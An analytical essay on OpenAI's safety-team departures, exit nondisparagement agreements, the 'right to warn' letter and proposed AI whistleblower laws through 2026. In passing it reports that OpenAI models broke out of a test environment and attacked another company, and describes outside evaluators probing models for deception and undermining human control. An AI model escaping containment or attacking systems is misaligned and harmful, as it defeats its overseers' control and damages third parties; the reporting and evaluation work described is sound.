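Rosie Campbell, who worked on Brundage's team from 2021 and left after OpenAI disbanded it, testified at the same trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined, that people often talked about AGI and safety, and that the company later became more focused on products. Under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to pursue its mission. Her testimony makes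 it more plausible that people on the team were unhappy in 2024, but it doesn't show what Brundage thought. Lovely allowed that Brundage might genuinely have "few gripes".

### What the numbers show

For the Brundage article, Lovely looked up four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only 5 of the 29 authors who had been at OpenAI were still there. He warned that he might have counted some people twice, and that five years is "an eternity" at a start-up. The figures imply that roughly 30 percent of the group left each year. That is a high rate, but he gave no figure for OpenAI's other early employees, so his count does not show whether safety and policy staff left unusually fast.

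He thought how they left was more telling. Seven people wrote a February 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Three of them had left to found Anthropic, and another, Sutskever, had tried to remove the chief executive. Only Alec Radford would remain at OpenAI after Brundage left.

Lovely's use of OpenAI's total headcount is less helpful. The company had grown from about 770 people to 1,700 in a year, and he wrote that the employees it was supposedly "nothing without" were now mostly different people. This would be true even if nobody had left, so it is not evidence of an exodus. The growth does show how quickly the old staff became a minority, which may well have changed the culture.

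Lovely also misstated the best-known statistic. He wrote that *Fortune* had reported in August 2024 that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left within a few months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) has "nearly half" in its headline and reports that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained, so about 14, or 47 percent, had left. This was an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had quit that April. Lovely cited the number without naming him, which presents one well-informed critic's estimate as the magazine's finding. The numerical error is small, and two more departures by October would have made the statement true, but it favours Lovely's argument.

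Kokotajlo's figure is more striking than Lovely's count because the people left so quickly. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. But he couldn't speak for all of their reasons, and he said some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams.

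CNN (2026) noted that it is "not unusual for high-level talent to bounce around" in the AI industry. OpenAI has also lost many people who did not work on safety, including at least seven researchers who went to Meta in 2025, and safety researchers have quit Anthropic too, according to ABC15. A fair test would compare the rates at which safety staff and other staff of similar seniority left OpenAI, and do the same for its rivals. Neither Lovely nor *Fortune* had the data for that.

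The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes. Schulman went to Anthropic and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, where Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, also went. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. A researcher who continues the same work elsewhere still contributes to the field, and may contribute more at a company that gives the work more computing power. But that person can no longer object when OpenAI is about to release something, so the exits hurt OpenAI's own safety even if the field as a whole is no worse off.

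Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent researchers who considered the fear that AI threatens humanity overhyped and AGI decades away. If they are right, a company can lose most of its AGI safety staff without becoming more dangerous. That view is harder to hold now that OpenAI's own models have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

### Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and the preparedness team

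Lovely's main original story about the safety teams came in April 2025 and concerned the preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he reported that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the job weeks earlier. Candela had announced this on LinkedIn the day before the story ran, writing cheerfully that after years in management he was now "an intern" on a team applying AI to health care.

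Lovely noticed the post, asked OpenAI about it and put it in context. Candela had held the job only since July 2024, when OpenAI moved his predecessor, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. OpenAI had not publicly announced that change either. A former senior employee told Lovely that at one point nobody else in a safety role at OpenAI had been "empowered at all". Another former employee complained that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to find out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept its promises and who was responsible.

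OpenAI's spokesperson told Lovely that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them, and would probably stay involved in some way. OpenAI had put all its safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and its leaders would serve one-year terms. Several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI published the new framework shortly after Lovely asked for comment but did not name the committee's members.

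"Abruptly" in the headline is a bit strong for a change that Candela described as a happy return to hands-on work. Lovely was more justified in asking who was now responsible. He pointed out that, of the staff he named as original members of the board's safety committee, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in similar jobs.

He also reported two more specific complaints. The first was that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although it had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publishing such results for frontier models (the most advanced ones). OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may be right, but the company had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report that called it a frontier model. The second came from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was "overall happy" with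 the new framework but noticed that it had dropped a promise to test versions of models specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering. These complaints are better evidence about safety practice than Candela's move, because anyone can check them against OpenAI's promises.

### The departures up to December 2026

Lovely wrote little new reporting on the safety teams after this, but they kept changing.

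| Date | Team | What happened | Where the work or the leader went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team | Other research groups |
| July 2024 | Preparedness | OpenAI reassigned Mądry | Candela took over |
| October 2024 | AGI readiness | Brundage resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team | Economic research, mission alignment and other teams |
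| Spring 2025 | Preparedness | Candela changed jobs | Several teams, under the Safety Advisory Group |
| February 2026 | Mission alignment | OpenAI disbanded the team after 16 months | Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke left | The research organisation |
| July–August 2026 | Preparedness | Press reports said OpenAI had disbanded the team, which it denied | Specialists reporting to the head of safety |

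Brundage's farewell message suggests that the mission alignment team at least partly succeeded his own AGI readiness team, since he was helping Achiam take over some of its projects. Some accounts treat mission alignment as the successor to Superalignment. The mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half.

Heidecke had run safety systems, the department responsible for testing and safeguards, since 2024. When he left, OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. Both can be true, since people who join a project early have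 more influence on how their colleagues build the model but may find it harder to tell them to stop. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving", but acknowledged there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety checks to release products faster.

OpenAI has reorganized its preparedness work more than once. It spread the work across several teams in 2025, and that December it was advertising for a new head of preparedness (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, who moved about five months later to studying AI systems that improve themselves. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), and said that research leaders for biological, cyber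 and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The disagreement is mostly about whether this arrangement counts as a team.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for spreading the work out. A separate risk team can write warnings that nobody acts on, and biological or cyber specialists may learn more when they work alongside the engineers. In early August 2026 the company also slowed its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a "critical" threshold, so its process could still hold a model back. OpenAI did not say who made that decision, as TNW pointed out, whereas under the old structure outsiders at least knew which team to ask.

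David Robinson, who had led the people who write OpenAI's safety documentation, resigned in October 2026 and announced his departure in *The Atlantic*. He acknowledged that resigning publicly from OpenAI had become something of a cliché. A reorganisation does not easily explain his departure. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* noted that he came from outside the Silicon Valley circles most worried about AI catastrophe. He had joined in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, but his three years there convinced him that he could not rule out the catastrophic risks. He now wants governments to regulate advanced AI roughly as they regulate nuclear power or aviation.

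The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni said they had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's reply that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said his job included talking to METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that his managers had objected to how he did it. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts. Dismissals should also be counted separately from resignations, because they reflect the employer's choices more than the employee's loss of faith.

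### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI generally responds that the research continues under other names. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, argued this during Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reported that he gave a figure of about 200 people, in groups working on safeguards, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour and investigations. Asked about the Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, he said other teams were doing some of their research.

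Kolter and Kokotajlo were counting different groups. Kokotajlo's 16 were people working on how to control future systems, while Kolter's 200 included those who write the rules for today's chatbot. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, so around 4 or 5 percent of employees worked on safety in Kolter's broad sense. His testimony refutes any suggestion that OpenAI has stopped doing safety work, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 do what the Superalignment team did, or whether "some" of the research means a little or nearly all of it.

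On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

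In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and this arrangement gives them less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

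The publication terms are better than critics might have feared. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

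## Exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter and the case for a whistleblower law

### How the exit agreements worked

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Their employment contracts had not mentioned this promise, only that they would forfeit vested equity if they refused to sign a "general release" on leaving. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far, and many employers ask for one. OpenAI's version, which it showed people as they were leaving, also included a nondisparagement agreement. In the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

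The secrecy helped the practice survive because people who knew about the clause could not warn colleagues or recruits. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, dates the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Garrison Lovely has written that the practice lasted about five years. His figure fits the threat to equity better, because OpenAI had no equity to offer before it created its for-profit arm in 2019.

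The agreement may not have been enforceable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. The commenter had not seen the contracts or checked California law, and an employee who relied on this argument would have risked losing a fortune if it failed in court. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that sweeping agreements of this kind discourage reporting even when void, because employees don't know they are void.

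### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose count of departing safety staff *Fortune* later published, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News organisations valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He had no particular accusation in mind, but wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He also wrote that he was a bit scared of media attention.

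Because Kokotajlo had not signed the exit agreement, he could describe what the others had to keep quiet about. Piper published her report on 17 May, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In the same post, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that the clause should never have been in any document.

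OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, the company also promised not to enforce the nondisparagement clauses and to drop them from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works. Altman's claim that he didn't know OpenAI could take equity back is weaker. Vox reported in a follow-up that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions that allowed it. This doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have signed them without reading them.

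Lovely later got part of this story wrong. In *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence’s Unique Risks*, a guest essay for *The New York Times* on 29 September, Lovely (2024) wrote that a departing employee had refused to sign and gone public in that newspaper in May, and that OpenAI then apologised. But Kokotajlo had gone public on LessWrong, and Vox had exposed the agreements. *The Times* ran its story about OpenAI insiders on 4 June, more than two weeks after the apology.

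### The "right to warn" letter

An open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), prompted that story. Kokotajlo had organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

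The signers wrote that AI's risks ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies for four commitments:

1. to stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
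3. to let current and former employees discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Held pointed to the board's new safety committee and to a hotline for anonymous concerns that had opened that spring. Ziegler told CNN it was hard to judge from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

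Others wanted to know what the signers had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this complaint in its title and also observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content. The letter warned of possible extinction but contained very few specific allegations. It dealt mainly with legal procedure, and its four principles concern how an employee may raise an alarm. Readers would have learned little about whether OpenAI was building something dangerous.

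Legal limits partly explain why the signers did not say more. Kokotajlo had avoided the exit agreement but was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. Yet at least one signer could make a specific and serious allegation without giving away a trade secret. Saunders (2024), who had spent three years at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that September that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

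### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. The SEC's rule on this is unusually strong because a company breaks it just by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, even if nobody stays silent as a result. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

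Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced a result. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that July, and in August Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long interest in whistleblowers, asked him how many employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities. Even a victory at the SEC would have had limited effect, because its rule protects people who report possible violations of securities law. Someone who thought a model was dangerous would still have needed to show that investors had been misled.

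OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. In 2026, AIWI credited OpenAI with being the only major AI company to have published its full policy, but warned that the policy's ban on retaliation might be a voluntary promise that employees could not enforce.

### Lovely's proposal and Markov's example

Lovely argued in his essay that whistleblower law usually protects people who report crimes, but AI can be "dangerous without being illegal". He did not expect Congress to regulate AI comprehensively soon, so he asked for one narrow federal law. It would protect employees who told Congress about a model they reasonably believed posed a significant safety risk. A special inspector general would receive their reports, and companies would have to tell staff about this channel. He compared AI workers with people who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act, who already have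 stronger protection than most.

Lovely's best evidence was a hypothetical case from Todor Markov, a safety researcher who had just left OpenAI after nearly six years. In it, a company promises to test its model for dangerous capabilities, then picks the results that make the model look safe. A worried employee doesn't know whom to tell and can't name a law that the company has broken. The company releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to build a new biological weapon. Several former OpenAI employees told Lovely that this was plausible. They did not say it had happened, so the case only supports an argument that the law has a gap.

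| Rule | Protection for Markov's employee | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older California law | Only if the employee reasonably suspects something illegal | In force |
| Older New York law | Possibly, if the danger to the public is serious and specific | In force |
| The letter's principles | Only if the company keeps its word | Voluntary |
| Lovely's proposal | Yes, for reports to Congress | Only partly reflected in later bills |
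| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the employee works on serious safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, for reports to managers or government | A bill in a Senate committee |

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a guide to existing state law, is the source for the difference between California and New York. A lawyer might argue that the cherry-picked tests in Markov's story deceived customers or investors and were therefore illegal even in 2024, but the employee would be risking a career on that argument. The letter's principles would give the employee a way to report the tests, but they depend on a promise from a company that, in this story, has just broken one. Lovely's proposed law would solve both of the employee's problems by naming a recipient for the report and removing the need to identify a crime. It would not stop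 the release, because he did not propose giving the inspector general any power over products.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, affects the example more than its critics acknowledge. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety warnings only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A novel bioweapon could easily meet that threshold. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report violations of the law itself. Markov's company might therefore break the law by publishing the flattering results, which would give the employee a crime to report after all.

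SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that legislators narrowed the group in late amendments. The person who ran Markov's tests would qualify. An engineer on another team who merely heard about them probably would not, though the older California law might now help, since the misleading statement would be illegal.

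### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. AIWI and LawAI, a legal research institute, trace it to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Releasing a model after hiding its worst test results looks like such a failure. Whistleblowers could report to a manager, a regulator, the police or any member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that such a breach or failure had occurred.

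Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay and legal costs. The bill uses the burden of proof from aviation law. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

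That rule would matter in disputes like the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute from January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but under the bill a court could make OpenAI produce its evidence.

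Congress has been slow to act on the bill. As of June 2026, it had not advanced since its referral to the Senate's health and labour committee 13 months earlier, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. This was even though 22 organisations had written to the committee's chairman urging him to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

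Supporters have since tried two other routes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also covers AI whistleblowers. The defence bill was still under negotiation in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees, and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive. Other AI legislation had no better prospects that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three further Senate proposals, none with a timetable for a vote.

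### Trade secrets, false alarms and vague thresholds

AI companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors and foreign spies. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, addresses this by distinguishing trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. This distinction works for a warning that managers ignored a test result, but less well when the danger lies in how the model was built, since an engineer may be unable to explain the risk without explaining the method. Lovely's proposal and Grassley's bill reduce the problem by protecting reports to government but not to the press. The letter's fourth principle is riskier for companies because it allows publication as a last resort.

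Employees will also sometimes be wrong. A reasonable-belief standard protects honest mistakes, as it must, because few people would report a danger if they lost their protection whenever an investigation cleared the company. A false alarm under Grassley's bill would do fairly little harm, since a report does not halt a product and officials can ignore a weak one. Still, the high burden of proof could make it expensive for an employer to dismiss a poor performer who had filed a complaint, which is a real drawback.

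The objection about vagueness is the most serious of the three. Lovely never defined "significant safety risk", though a short newspaper essay left little room for it. Grassley's bill uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which courts have applied to federal employees for decades, so it starts with some case law. SB 53's casualty threshold looks more precise, but an employee has to estimate harm that has not happened yet, and nobody can say with confidence whether a flaw in a model would kill 5 people or 500.

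Grassley's bill is much broader than the law Lovely asked for. It defines artificial intelligence to include any system that learns from data and improves, except AI embedded in common products such as word processors, and it sets no minimum size for employers. It could cover a small firm that uses AI to screen job applicants. This breadth makes sense if the aim is to protect workers generally, but it gives businesses with no connection to catastrophic risk a reason to oppose the bill.

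The bill might not even have protected Kokotajlo. It forbids retaliation against people for reporting something, whereas OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign a contract. The bill would stop a company from using such a contract against someone who went to Congress, but not necessarily from offering it, and it does not protect criticism in the press. Sayidali and two colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and ban silencing agreements outright. They would also name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation and protect unpaid outside testers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which all three helped write, had already worked through such changes but still judged that the bill met most of what a strong law requires. They are advocates for whistleblowers, but the gap over equity is plain from the bill's text.

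### From whistleblowers to organised workers

By the spring of 2026 Lovely was putting more of his hope in collective action. In May, Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted to form a union, the first at a leading AI company. They were angry about military work, including a deal that allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Google's AI on classified projects. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely relied on *The Guardian* for the news and added his own interpretation.

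He argued that AI researchers are powerful because their employers cannot yet train better models without them. But the researchers are working to automate AI research, and once they succeed, a company can buy more chips instead of keeping its staff happy. He concluded that they will lose their bargaining power before other people do and should use it while they can. The DeepMind organisers were considering "research strikes", in which staff would keep making small updates but withhold work likely to improve important products. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A whistleblower law would give them neither, because it only protects people who report a danger.

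Lovely admitted that gentler methods were failing. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after its staff protested, but Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, but both companies still made deals with the Pentagon. He thought workers could still influence such contracts, but did not expect them to stop their employers from building machines that replace human labour.

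OpenAI's employees showed how much power they have when they forced Altman's return in 2023, but their share sale depended on his return. A union would not remove that conflict of interest, because researchers who hold much of their wealth in their employer's equity would put their savings at risk by striking.
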